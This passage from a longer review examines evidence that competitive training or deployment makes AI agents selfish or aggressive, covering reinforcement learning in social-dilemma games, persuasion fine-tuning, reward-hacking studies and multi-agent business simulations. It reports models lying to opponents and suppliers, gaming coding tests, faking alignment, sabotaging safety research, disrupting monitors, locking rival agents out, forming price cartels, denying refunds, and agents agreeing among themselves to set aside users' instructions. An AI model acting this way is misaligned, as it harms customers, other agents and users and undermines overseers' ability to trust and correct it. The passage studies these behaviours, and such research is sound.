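| Player follows the plan | R = 50 | S = 25 |
| Player always claims everything | T = 52.5 | P = 27.5 |

These payoffs make a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both greed and fear give players a reason to defect. The temptation is small, since a player who exploits a cooperative partner gains 2.5 points a round, while the partner loses 25.

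In all three games, every model family ended up at or near the payoff for greedy play. The popular summary, that cooperative models turned selfish, fits the Prisoner's Dilemma best, because all the models began above the greedy payoff there and drifted down to it. In the two sharing games, only the Qwen models exceeded that payoff for a while before falling back to it. The Llama and Gemma models played badly at first and then moved directly to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the models learned to tell each other their hands truthfully but still claim all the coins.

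Piche and colleagues found that a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters learned to lie when trained against a different opponent, GPT-OSS-120B. This much larger open model from OpenAI did not learn during the experiment. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen model began to exploit it. In some rounds the Qwen model falsely said that scissors beat rock, so the coins were worth more to it, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and claimed less. GPT-5 Nano accepted the same false claim in a single training run. Both deceived models were set to reason only briefly, which may have made them easier to fool.

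This is good evidence that reinforcement learning for individual gain can remove a model's default tendency to cooperate, as supporters of the forecast claim. But it provides little evidence about aggression, because none of the games lets a player disable or block a partner. The models could learn to lie and grab but not to attack.

### A remedy for greed

The remedy that Piche and colleagues propose, Advantage Alignment, is an opponent-shaping method cheap enough for large models. Ordinary training reinforces agent 1's move at time t in proportion to its advantage, A¹, which is how much better the agent did afterwards than in other runs of the same game. Advantage Alignment uses this quantity instead:

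$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma A^2_t \sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k$$

A² is the partner's advantage, γ is the discount factor and β sets the weight of the added term. The sum is positive if agent 1 has done well lately and negative if it has done badly. So training favours moves that also help the partner after good rounds and moves that hurt the partner after bad rounds, which is close to Tit for Tat.

In Trust-and-Split, Qwen agents trained this way averaged 41.6 points against each other, compared with 27.5 for the greedy ones. When the researchers trained a new agent against one of the higher-scoring agents, the new agent learned to cooperate. But two of the eight training runs still ended with greedy agents, and all three runs with another model, Olmo 3, broke down into malformed text. The agents also somewhat exploited partners who cooperated unconditionally, scoring 44.9 to their partners' 37.1.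 Like the earlier opponent-shaping methods, this one needs inside information about the other agent during training, in this case its advantages.

Piche and colleagues tested their models against new opponents, but only in the games used for training. They did not test how the greedy models would act outside those games, such as when given access to a shared server or someone else's files.

### Spread to similar games

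The earliest relevant work trained models to behave better. *MoralReason* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which Tennant and colleagues fine-tuned a language model (trained it further for a particular purpose) on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with explicit moral rewards. One reward was based on the model's actions, as in duty-based ethics, and another on the consequences for everybody, as in utilitarianism. The model then applied what it had learned to other similar games.

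*MoralReason* objects that the training was too long, and the test games too similar to the training game, to show that the model had generalised. This seems fair as a limit on the wider claim, because small games in a common format can test whether a model has learned something broader than one payoff table but can't distinguish a moral principle from a habit tied to the format. Only the principle would be much use in a negotiation with a supplier.

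In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025) tested whether training carried over to slightly less similar games. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on Prisoner's Dilemmas in which one player moves after seeing the other's choice. One version learned from examples of self-interested choices and the other from examples of moral ones. They then tested both on trust games, where a player decides whether to rely on another's willingness to repay, and on ultimatum games, where one player proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. In the trust games, the two versions were almost identical on one of two measures of strategy, but on the other the moral version averaged 0.88 and the self-interested one 0.55. So a preference learned in one kind of game affected play in another. However, the researchers chose the preferences these models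 learned, whereas the models of Piche and colleagues learned greedy behavior on their own.

Experience with one game can also make agents play another worse. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) put agents through a curriculum of increasingly complex games, which lowered their payoffs by 27.4% in a repeated public goods game where players could punish each other. This does not necessarily mean the agents became more selfish, since confused agents also score badly. In the same study, letting agents send a single word raised cooperation in a four-player Stag Hunt from 0% to 48.3%, so changing a game's rules can greatly affect behavior even without retraining the model.

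### From number games to other tasks

*Pedagogical Games* comes closest to answering the question directly. The researchers fine-tuned a language model only on multiplayer numerical games, using moral rewards but no moral language. They then placed it in interactive environments with unrelated content, where the training reduced harmful actions by up to 35%.

This is the best evidence so far that playing games can change a model's behavior elsewhere, but 35% was the largest reduction, not the typical one. Repeated public goods games produced the effect, while two-player reciprocity games did not. The complexity of the environment also had to suit the model's ability.

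Selfish training might spread in the same way, since nothing about the network obviously favours the spread of good conduct over bad. But the effects of training on two-player games did not spread in *Pedagogical Games*, and all three games of Piche and colleagues have two players, so greed learned in those three may well not carry over. If greed does spread, it may do so more easily than restraint, or less easily because developers train general-purpose models against harmful conduct from the start. Finding out would require running the experiment with selfish rewards.

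### Competing for customers, votes and attention

Commercial competition gives developers a more ordinary reason to train models to beat rivals. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win simulated contests in sales, elections and social media.

In the sales contest, a model wrote two pitches for a real product. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different personal histories, each commented on the pitches and chose one. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. The election contest used candidates' biographies, and the social media contest used news articles. Each contest had 1,024 items for training and 1,024 others for testing.

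GPT-4o checked the test messages for misconduct. The table gives the share of messages it flagged before training and after training with text feedback.

| Misconduct | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
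| Unsafe encouragement on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misconduct rose in nine of the ten comparisons, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. The largest increase was in Qwen's disinformation on social media, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. El and Zou correctly report this as a rise of 188.6%, but the percentage is easy to misread without the low starting point. In the tenth comparison, Llama's disinformation on social media fell by more than a quarter.

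The abstract also pairs figures from different training runs: a 6.3% increase in sales and a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. The Llama model that gained 6.3 points was trained without the customers' comments, and its misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. The 14% rise came from the Llama model trained with those comments, which gained 5.9 points.

A larger problem is that El and Zou compared trained models only with untrained ones, so some of the extra misconduct may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from selection by customers. A model fine-tuned on randomly chosen pitches would have helped separate the two. There is some reason to suspect fine-tuning itself, because Qwen's misrepresentation rose most, from 0.9% to 1.4%, in a run that left its sales practically unchanged.

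The results also varied with the audience. When El and Zou replaced the personal histories with demographic details such as age and income, misrepresentation still rose by an average of 18% and populist rhetoric by 19%. Disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

Even taken at face value, these results do not show misconduct spreading to other tasks, because the models were tested on new items but on the same tasks they had trained on. A sales model that invents a silicone case has learned something that wins sales, much as a Gathering agent learned to tag because tagging won apples. That supports the argument from incentives. El and Zou did not test whether the same model would also lie in a report to its owner. The results aren't evidence of aggression between agents either, because the models misled customers and voters rather than each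 other.

El and Zou tested whether the persuasive skill learned with simulated customers carried over to real people, and it did. They showed people pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama model and one from the model trained with text feedback. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly the advantage it had with simulated customers. However, the participants only stated a preference, and the test didn't examine whether false claims were the reason for it.

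### Cheating on code and framing a colleague

The widest reported spread of behavior beyond the training tasks began with cheating rather than a social dilemma. Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing what the developer wanted, for instance by tampering with the tests that are supposed to check a program. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied it at the AI company Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a model about reward hacks, either in its prompt or through invented documents, and then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training.

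The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to coding rewards. It pretended to share its developers' aims in half of its responses on one test and sabotaged AI safety research in 12% of cases, though nobody had trained it to do either. Reading the invented documents alone did not raise the overall rate of misconduct, which suggests that learning to cheat caused the increase.

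Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce this at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. They also trained comparison models on the same tasks with the loopholes closed. This control matters because further training can change a model's behavior even if the model never cheats.

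Cheating was easy to reproduce, but wider misconduct was much less consistent. When the prompt described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to use them under most training settings. When the models knew of the loopholes only from documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat but neither GPT-OSS model did. After the document-based training, one run of the smaller Olmo model scored 12.8% for misconduct, averaged over six tests. More than four fifths of that came from one test, in which the model framed a colleague 65% of the time. A second run framed the colleague 39% of the time.

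Framing a colleague is closer to aggression than anything in the sales or coin games, because it directly harms someone else. Both Olmo models did it significantly more often than their comparison models. The smaller model's overall score is harder to interpret, because its comparison model had also drifted towards misconduct even though it had not cheated.

Misconduct did not always spread. When GPT-OSS-120B learned to cheat from prompts, its misconduct elsewhere hardly increased. When Golechha and colleagues accidentally combined the documents with the prompts, the model's misconduct fell significantly. The documents alone raised misconduct in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning, an effect MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen. Some of the spread may therefore come from reading about cheating rather than from being rewarded for it.

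Narrow training can make a model misbehave in unrelated tests, depending on the model and the set-up. This shows that the middle view is incomplete in principle, but not yet that training on a game of scarce apples or divided coins would have the same effect.

### Whether the developer's rules matter more than the reward

MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that if they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it cheated as much as before but misbehaved less elsewhere. One explanation is that a model with permission to cheat learns only a trick for that task, and no longer learns something general about breaking rules to earn a reward.

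If this is right, greed in an explicit game may carry over to other settings less than cheating. Claiming ten coins in Trust-and-Split and tagging in Gathering are both legal moves, whereas the models in the prompted coding experiment were rewarded for doing what their instructions forbade. A firm that tells its trading agent to deal honestly and then rewards it for profits made by lying would be closer to the coding case. This is a guess based on a result about code, but a researcher could test it by training two copies of a model on the same social dilemma, with instructions that permit selfish play for one copy and forbid it for the other.

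### Whether later safety training removes the effect

Sceptics can object that no responsible developer would release a model straight from such training. The usual next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide the reward. This step might remove any bad habits the model learned from a game.

The Anthropic experiment tested safety training on models that had learned reward hacking, and the training worked only in part. Afterward, the models behaved well in some contexts but still misbehaved in tasks where they acted as agents. MacDiarmid and colleagues conclude that safety training has to cover the whole range of situations in which a model will work. Partial success also makes testing harder, because a developer who checked only the contexts that the safety training had covered would see a well-behaved model.

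Earlier safety training does not reliably prevent this either. The Qwen model that learned to deceive GPT-OSS-120B was a finished general-purpose model, already trained to follow instructions. GPT-OSS-120B resisted the spread of misconduct in the UK experiments, possibly because of OpenAI's earlier training. But the smaller GPT-OSS model, which OpenAI had also trained, disrupted the system monitoring it in 18% of cases on one test after learning to cheat.

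Another common safeguard penalises a model for moving too far from its starting point during training. El and Zou cite work in which this reduced misconduct but also hurt performance, so a firm under competitive pressure might skip it. In the UK experiments it didn't clearly help. When the prompt described the loopholes, the smaller Olmo model's misconduct score was 4.0% without the penalty and 4.3% with the strongest one. Models trained with a high penalty also cheated more often without mentioning it in their written reasoning, which would make the cheating harder for a supervisor to spot.

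The objection is strongest for training inside a large AI company, where more safety training can follow, and much weaker if the competitive training comes last. A business can download an open model, fine-tune it on its own sales and deploy it without anyone else's approval, as El and Zou did in simulation. Companies that offer fine-tuning as a service can refuse some jobs. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI, the service rejected the election task because of its subject, but they found no comparable restriction on training a model to sell products or attract attention.

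## Language-model agents in simulated workplaces and in real ones

Developers and testers have also observed finished commercial models without training them further. In some tests the models ran simulated shops or worked on a software project with other agents. In others they ran shops with real stock, staff and customers. If a model's readiness to attack or exploit rivals carries over between settings, it should appear in both kinds of test. So far, models in the simulations have committed sabotage, fixed prices and broken promises, while those running real shops have mostly made strange purchases and given unwise discounts. This difference may not mean that aggression fails to carry over, because the real shops lacked most of what set the simulated agents against each other.

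### Three agents and one program

The clearest case of aggression between language-model agents comes from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which the company's Frontier Red Team published in August. The researchers started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). A fourth machine ran a Python program, which each agent had instructions to rewrite in a different programming language from the others. At first, none of the agents knew the others existed. The researchers observed them for four hours and ran the test 120 times with each model.

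The three instructions were incompatible, so one agent's progress undid another's. All the models soon concluded that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage those agents while protecting their own work. They locked each other's accounts, ran programs that repeatedly shut down a rival's work, and disguised their own code as a rival's.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. An episode ended by force if an agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a solution. Some episodes never settled. Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models, reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, or about 118 of 120. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or did not settle. With Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models, most episodes settled within two hours.

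The 98% figure describes how episodes ended, not whether they were peaceful throughout. In some Mythos episodes, one agent locked the others out, then later restored their access and agreed to a truce. More capable models could also use force sooner. In a real company, a later truce would do little to make up for a service outage the conflict had already caused.

The agents apologised, often in notes left in the shared code. They removed their harmful programs, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to decide. "My peers have behaved with integrity," one copy of Opus 4.8 wrote, before admitting that it had behaved badly itself. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents instead held a contest to see which version of the program performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and it won. The two losers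 accepted the result. This ended the fighting, but the agents had agreed among themselves that two of them would not do what their users had asked.

### Where the likeness to tagging fails

Locking a rival's account is much like tagging in Gathering, since an agent benefits only by stopping the rival from interfering. Nobody told the agents to lock accounts, which answers part of the objection that selfish agents in other experiments were following selfish prompts.

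The two cases differ in what the agents believed. The agents in the software test mistook conflicting instructions for hostility, and some stopped escalating once they recognised the mistake. A Gathering agent had no view of its rival's purposes, and the rival really was taking its apples. Telling the agent that its rival meant no harm would have changed nothing, even if it could have understood the message.

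Still, the agents were right that the others stood in their way. Clearing up the misunderstanding did not allow all three to succeed, because their instructions still conflicted. An agent that cared only about finishing its own version would have had little reason to make peace once it had locked the others out, yet some Mythos agents did. Something besides the immediate task must have influenced them, probably their earlier training, as sceptics would expect.

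The test also fits the middle view fairly well. Its conditions favoured conflict, since only one version could replace the old program, the agents could disable each other, and the benefit was immediate. Fighting was probably also the easier skill. A capable model could sabotage another with a few commands, but to arrange a truce it had to work out what the others had been told, find a way to reach them and propose something they would accept. That makes the setting less like Gathering than like Wolfpack, where larger networks cooperated more. The newer models' greater success at making peace is consistent with this.

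It is only loosely consistent, though. Newer models differ from older ones in training as well as ability, and Anthropic found that how well models broke out of the conflict did not improve steadily with general capability. The researchers also did not vary scarcity. They could, for instance, have let two versions of the program run side by side in some episodes and counted the lockouts. Without such a comparison, the test shows that agents will disable each other under these conditions, but not that scarcity makes them do so more often.

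In another, roughly comparable experiment, Anthropic told groups of 10 to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game together in 12 hours. The agents shared a goal but coordinated badly. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided such conflicts by rarely editing each other's files. The game-building agents abandoned work and became isolated, whereas the agents given incompatible instructions in the earlier experiment sabotaged each other. The experiments differed in many other ways, including prompts that told the game-building agents to work together, so the comparison only weakly suggests that the incompatible instructions caused the sabotage.

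### A flooded queue and a price floor

Another experiment from the same report did involve a scarce shared resource. Agents managed queues of computing jobs on a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, they soon flooded the system with requests from programs that asked for access 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, more than 20,000 for each of the 117 jobs the system accepted.

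This resembles the crawlers that overload small websites and the large anonymous groups that Willis and colleagues simulated. It is a good example of defection, but the agents were not targeting one another. Anthropic attributes such failures partly to the agents' similarity. Copies of one model in the same situation tend to choose the same action, and an action that does little harm when one agent takes it can bring down a system when all of them do. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, the agents also settled on one strategy and all defected at the same time. This does not arise in Gathering, because its two agents learned separately and could end up with different policies.

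Similar agents can also find it easier to agree. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand game, a standard model in which sellers of the same product each set a price and buyers choose the cheapest. In theory, competition drives the price down to cost. The agents all paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they could message each other privately, they began to collude almost immediately and explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

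The private messages are clear evidence of collusion. The matching prices alone are weaker evidence, because competing sellers with equal costs should also end up at the same price. The difference is that colluding sellers keep the price further above cost. Matching prices are also hard to interpret when they come from the pricing software that firms already use.

The members of a cartel cooperate with each other, which is close to the opposite of aggression, but they do so at buyers' expense. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, using methods that other agents had shared. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites no evidence so far that any of the agents tried to report or stop the attack. A test that measured only how agents treat each other could therefore give a good score to a group that does serious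 harm to outsiders.

### Rival vending machines

The longest-running series of business simulations comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests how AI agents run businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs one simulated vending machine for a year. The model looks for suppliers, negotiates, sets prices and answers complaints, and its score is its bank balance at the end. It has no competitors. In a separate version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

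Press accounts have confused the single-agent version with the Arena, where models compete. Claude Opus 5's much-quoted balance of $11,182 comes from the single-agent version, for which Andon Labs lists an average of $11,181.87 over five runs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) attributes the figure to "competitive vending machine operation" and says the model reached it while breaking agreements with rivals, but those runs had no rivals. In the Arena, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, Opus 5 finished second with about $7,000, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

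Andon Labs has tested successive Claude models in the Arena. It described the May, June and September 2026 rounds in its own posts, but the accounts of Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 here come from summaries by Claude World and Inc. Russia.

| Round (2026) | Claude model | Rivals named | Conduct on prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and one other | organised a cartel with all three rivals |
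| May | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | joined price agreements, but less often than earlier models |
| June | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | the only model to propose price agreements in five runs |
| July | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | proposed or joined price agreements in all six runs, and broke 11 |
| September | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | did not collude |

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, although testers found none of the lying or attempts to control competitors that they had seen in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. In one run, it considered whether anyone might report it for collusion, decided that the simulation allowed such agreements, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also frequently threatened a price war against agents that undercut the agreed price.

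Two weeks later, Fable 5's behavior was again closer to that of the earlier models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how the model planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so it could dictate the competitor's prices, and invented a lower quote to get a better deal from a supplier. Opus 4.8 accepted Fable 5's invitations to fix prices, but GPT-5.5 never did.

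The pattern had changed again by September, when none of the three models in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) colluded but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

### An agreement that lasted less than a day

In the July round, according to Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle, when the wholesale price was $1.50. Once the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus 5 also charged $2.14. Sol then complained to the simulated management that Opus 5 had broken the agreement and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5.

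Sellers who agree on a price can each gain by undercutting it. Suppose customers buy 300 bottles, always from the cheapest machine, and divide equally when prices are the same. If all three sellers charge $2.15 for bottles that cost them $1.50, each sells 100 and earns 100 × $0.65 = $65. A seller that alone charges $2.14 sells all 300 and earns 300 × $0.64 = $192, while the others earn nothing. If everyone then charges $2.14, each earns $64. The first seller to undercut therefore earns $127 more at first and only $1 less afterwards if the price cuts stop there. The loss is much greater if they continue towards $1.50.

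The sellers face a social dilemma with both greed and fear, in which undercutting is defection but not aggression. Sol's complaint comes closer to tagging, because disqualification would have taken a rival out of the market. But TechRepublic reports that the management only ever sent an automatic reply, so complaints, the Arena's nearest equivalent to the beam, did not work. The threats of a price war and Fable 5's plan to control a rival's supplies are also steps towards aggression. A simulation in which complaints sometimes led to disqualification would better test whether these models learn to remove competitors.

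The customers at the shared location are the scarce resource. In September, all three models earned less on average in the Arena than alone: GPT-6 Sol earned $10,530 compared with $14,428 alone, Grok 4.7 $7,930 compared with $10,537, and Opus 5.5 $8,094 compared with $9,235. This gave them a reason to fix prices, but they did not, so competition for customers was evidently not enough to produce collusion in every model.

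### What changed between the versions

The rivals changed each time a Claude model was tested, so the table is not a reliable record of each model's character. A model that accepts proposals but never makes them will join cartels when it meets Fable 5 but not when it meets only GPT-5.5. The Concordia contest had the same problem, since agents' rankings depended on their partners.

Andon Labs made a somewhat better comparison by running 24 further business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this wide in either direction would arise by chance about one time in ten. The difference is probably real, but there were too few runs to be sure. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, and some of the extra collusion may come from the extra contact.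 Contact can't explain all of it, because the share of Fable 5's emails that tried to coordinate with rivals was more than double Opus 4.8's.

According to TechFeed, Anthropic had announced in July that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Yet in the Arena, Opus 5 invented offers to push suppliers' prices down and made competitors promises that it already planned to break. Both findings can be correct if deception depends heavily on the setting, but then neither reliably predicts what the model would do in another setting.

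Misconduct didn't reliably lead to higher profits either, which matters for the argument that markets will select exploitative agents. Fable 5 finished behind both rivals in June, including GPT-5.5, which had refused every cartel. In July, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one, but Sol made the most money. A company choosing between Opus 5 and Sol on the Arena result would have picked Sol, even though it paid customers far more in refunds. TechRepublic reports that Sol paid $655 over the six runs and Opus 5 paid $8.54, a difference of about $108 a run, or roughly 1.5% of Opus 5's final balance.

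Based on the single-agent ranking, the same company would have made the opposite choice. Opus 5 ranked first on it in July, and Inc. Russia reports that the model deliberately ignored requests from customers entitled to refunds. Neither comparison shows how much the misconduct itself affected the results, since the models also differed in how well they negotiated and stocked their machines. For example, Opus 4.8, which lied less than its predecessors, sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7. To isolate the effect of misconduct, testers would need to run one model with and without the option to collude.

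### Twenty models and the cost of thinking

Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs to study 20 commercial models in the same kind of business, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek v3.2. The Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* describes their working paper, which is still under peer review. Some agents worked alone, and others shared a market with three rivals they could email. The researchers told the agents to maximise profit for a year, but neither told them to break rules nor forbade it.

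The researchers reported a "broad pattern" of misconduct. Agents denied refunds by describing defects as normal variation, made up company policies to avoid accepting returns, and fixed prices. Three formed a cartel, which they named the Bay Street Triumvirate. When one member discovered another undercutting the agreed price, it called this a "declaration of war," and the cartel broke up.

This makes it harder to attribute the Arena results to something peculiar to Claude, although it is not an independent replication, because Andon Labs took part in both. Almost any model that can competently pursue a goal might behave this way if it is told to maximize profit unconditionally, its customers can't go to court and its managers don't intervene.

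The agents paid $2 a day to operate and a fee for the text they generated, so thinking longer cost them money. In their reasoning records, they went from deciding individual refunds carefully to rejecting most requests, often without looking at them. Unlike the agents in Gathering, these agents could deliberate, but they did less of it when it became expensive. A business that pays for every word its agents generate might create the same pressure, which would make its agents less different in practice from those in Gathering.

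### Shops with real customers

Real trials began in 2025 with Anthropic's Project Vend, in which a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. In the first phase, the model sold goods below cost, gave discounts to employees who asked for them and lost money. Radio Royal reports that hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, plagued the trial. For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, better tools and a second agent as manager. The business did better, but employees could still talk the agents into bad deals. Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) reports that people at *The Wall Street Journal* quickly manipulated an agent that ran a vending machine in their newsroom.

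The physical shops that Andon Labs opened later have mostly been in the news for poor purchasing. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) covers Andon Market in San Francisco, where an agent called Luna chooses the products and sets the prices. Willison (2026) quotes the company's account of an agent called Mona, which ordered 120 eggs for a café in Stockholm that had no stove. When told that nobody could cook them, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed such purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

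None of this is aggression. Project Vend and the newsroom machine suggest excessive generosity, or at least an inability to refuse a persistent customer, and the later shops suggest ordinary incompetence. By contrast, Claude World reports that Opus 4.6, looking back on its simulated year, listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes.

Differences between the customers may explain part of the contrast. A simulated customer can do little if the agent ignores a complaint, whereas an office employee can write again, invent a better argument or enlist colleagues, and a model trained to be helpful may eventually give way. But agents were gullible in both settings. In one simulated run, Opus 4.8 lost more than $9,000 to a supplier that sold it an expensive "membership". Of the behaviours in these trials, gullibility seems the most likely to carry over from simulation to real business, and it makes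 an agent a victim more often than an aggressor.

### Different goals, rivals and oversight

The absence of aggression in the real shops doesn't strongly support the sceptics, because the shops mostly didn't offer comparable reasons and opportunities for it.

Luna's goal was much looser than that of the Arena agents, which had a balance to maximise and competitors to beat. Blooloop's *Andon Market* reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and then handed the premises over to the agent to "do whatever it wanted with it". An agent with that instruction can fill a shop with candles without failing at its task.

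The real deployments also lacked rival agents. Luna and Mona each ran a shop, with no other AI agent selling the same goods nearby. Project Vend's second phase involved several agents, but they worked for one business. Project Deal came closer to a market of competing interests. In that trial, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents trade real belongings for them, and the agents completed 186 deals. Because the agents represented different people, the trial counts as evidence that language models can bargain peacefully with real goods at stake. But a sale requires the consent of both sides, a buyer gains nothing by disabling the seller, and an agent that dislikes an offer can look for another. The agents therefore had little reason to disable one another, and the trial gave them no equivalent of the beam to do it with.

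Oversight was stricter in the real trials. Luna hired two full-time workers, but Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on the agent's judgement alone. The trial therefore can't show whether Luna would have underpaid its staff. Human workers could also see mistakes and object to them, as the baristas did. In the Arena, by contrast, Opus 5 concluded that ignoring refund emails would save money because there was no clear penalty.

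The trials also used different models. The model that ran a real shop generously in 2025 was older and less capable than the models that formed cartels in simulation in 2026. The difference in behavior could come from the model, the setting or both, and these trials don't separate the two effects.

Anthropic says that behaviour it had observed in a real deployment inspired the test with three conflicting agents. This is the one report of trouble in real use, and the most direct sign that agents may obstruct each other outside simulations. Anthropic does not describe the original behaviour, though, so the agents might have locked each other out or merely overwritten each other's files. The report shows that the situation can arise, but not how often it does or how far agents go.

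### Whether the models knew it was a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested or is in a simulation, could also explain the gap between simulated and real conduct. An agent that recognizes its customers are simulated may treat cheating them as part of a game. Fable 5 did not pay a refund, writing that it could skip the payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". If awareness accounts for the misconduct, the same model should behave better with real customers, and the Arena would be a poor guide to its conduct in real business.

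The records from the Arena support the weaker conclusion that awareness of being in a simulation may make misconduct easier, but that something else must determine which rules a model breaks and how often. In one run, Fable 5 rejected price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then later considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It had recognised the simulation before it refused, so recognition alone can't explain why it changed its mind. It also refused to commit insurance fraud when Andon Labs tried to make it, although the fraud would have hurt nobody real. Inc. Russia reports that in July all three models knew they were in a simulation, but one broke 11 agreements and another broke one.

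Andon Labs tentatively suggests that what Fable 5 would do depended more on the chance of detection than on the severity of the harm. Quiet price agreements and small lies are harder to spot than outright fraud. If Andon Labs is right, how deployed agents behave would depend on how well their owners monitor them, and an unsupervised agent with real customers might behave no better than one in a simulation.

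Awareness of the simulation can also make a model behave better in a test than it would elsewhere. When Opus 4.8 declined to do something unethical, it usually seemed to do so to avoid the consequences. It reasoned about what punishments the simulation might contain, and in one case skipped an agreement because it was "probably against the rules". Andon Labs contrasts this with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused to collude, citing ethics and integrity. A model that behaves well because it suspects it is being checked could behave worse when it believes it isn't. The simulations could therefore overstate the danger for some models and understate it for others.

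The behavior in the software test is harder to attribute to a belief that the situation wasn't real. One copy of Mythos Preview considered cutting off the other agents' access and described this as "potentially harmful to real colleagues", so it allowed that the victims might be real. This is one passage from hundreds of episodes, and the model may have had doubts about the setting that it did not write down. But an agent that mistakes another's work for sabotage has a motive to fight back whether or not it thinks the situation is real.

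A model's written reasoning is uncertain evidence of why it acted. A model may mention the simulation because believing in it led the model to cheat, or it may choose the profitable action first and add the excuse afterwards. Andon Labs favours the second explanation for much of what Fable 5 wrote. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to change whether a model believes it is in a simulation while keeping its incentives the same.

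Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, accepts that the models recognized the simulation but thinks the results still matter. He argues in Inc. Russia that people can usually tell a game from real life, and that nobody has shown that current models can. This is a reasonable argument for caution before handing a business to such an agent, but anyone claiming that the simulated behavior carries over still needs evidence that the agent would cheat real customers.

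*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2026) proposes turning the operating histories of Andon Labs' cafés, stores and radio stations into repeatable tests. A model given a week of real supplier emails and customer complaints might find it harder to recognise a test, and testers could compare its decisions with those an agent made when the money was real.

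## Pricing and trading algorithms in simulation and in real markets

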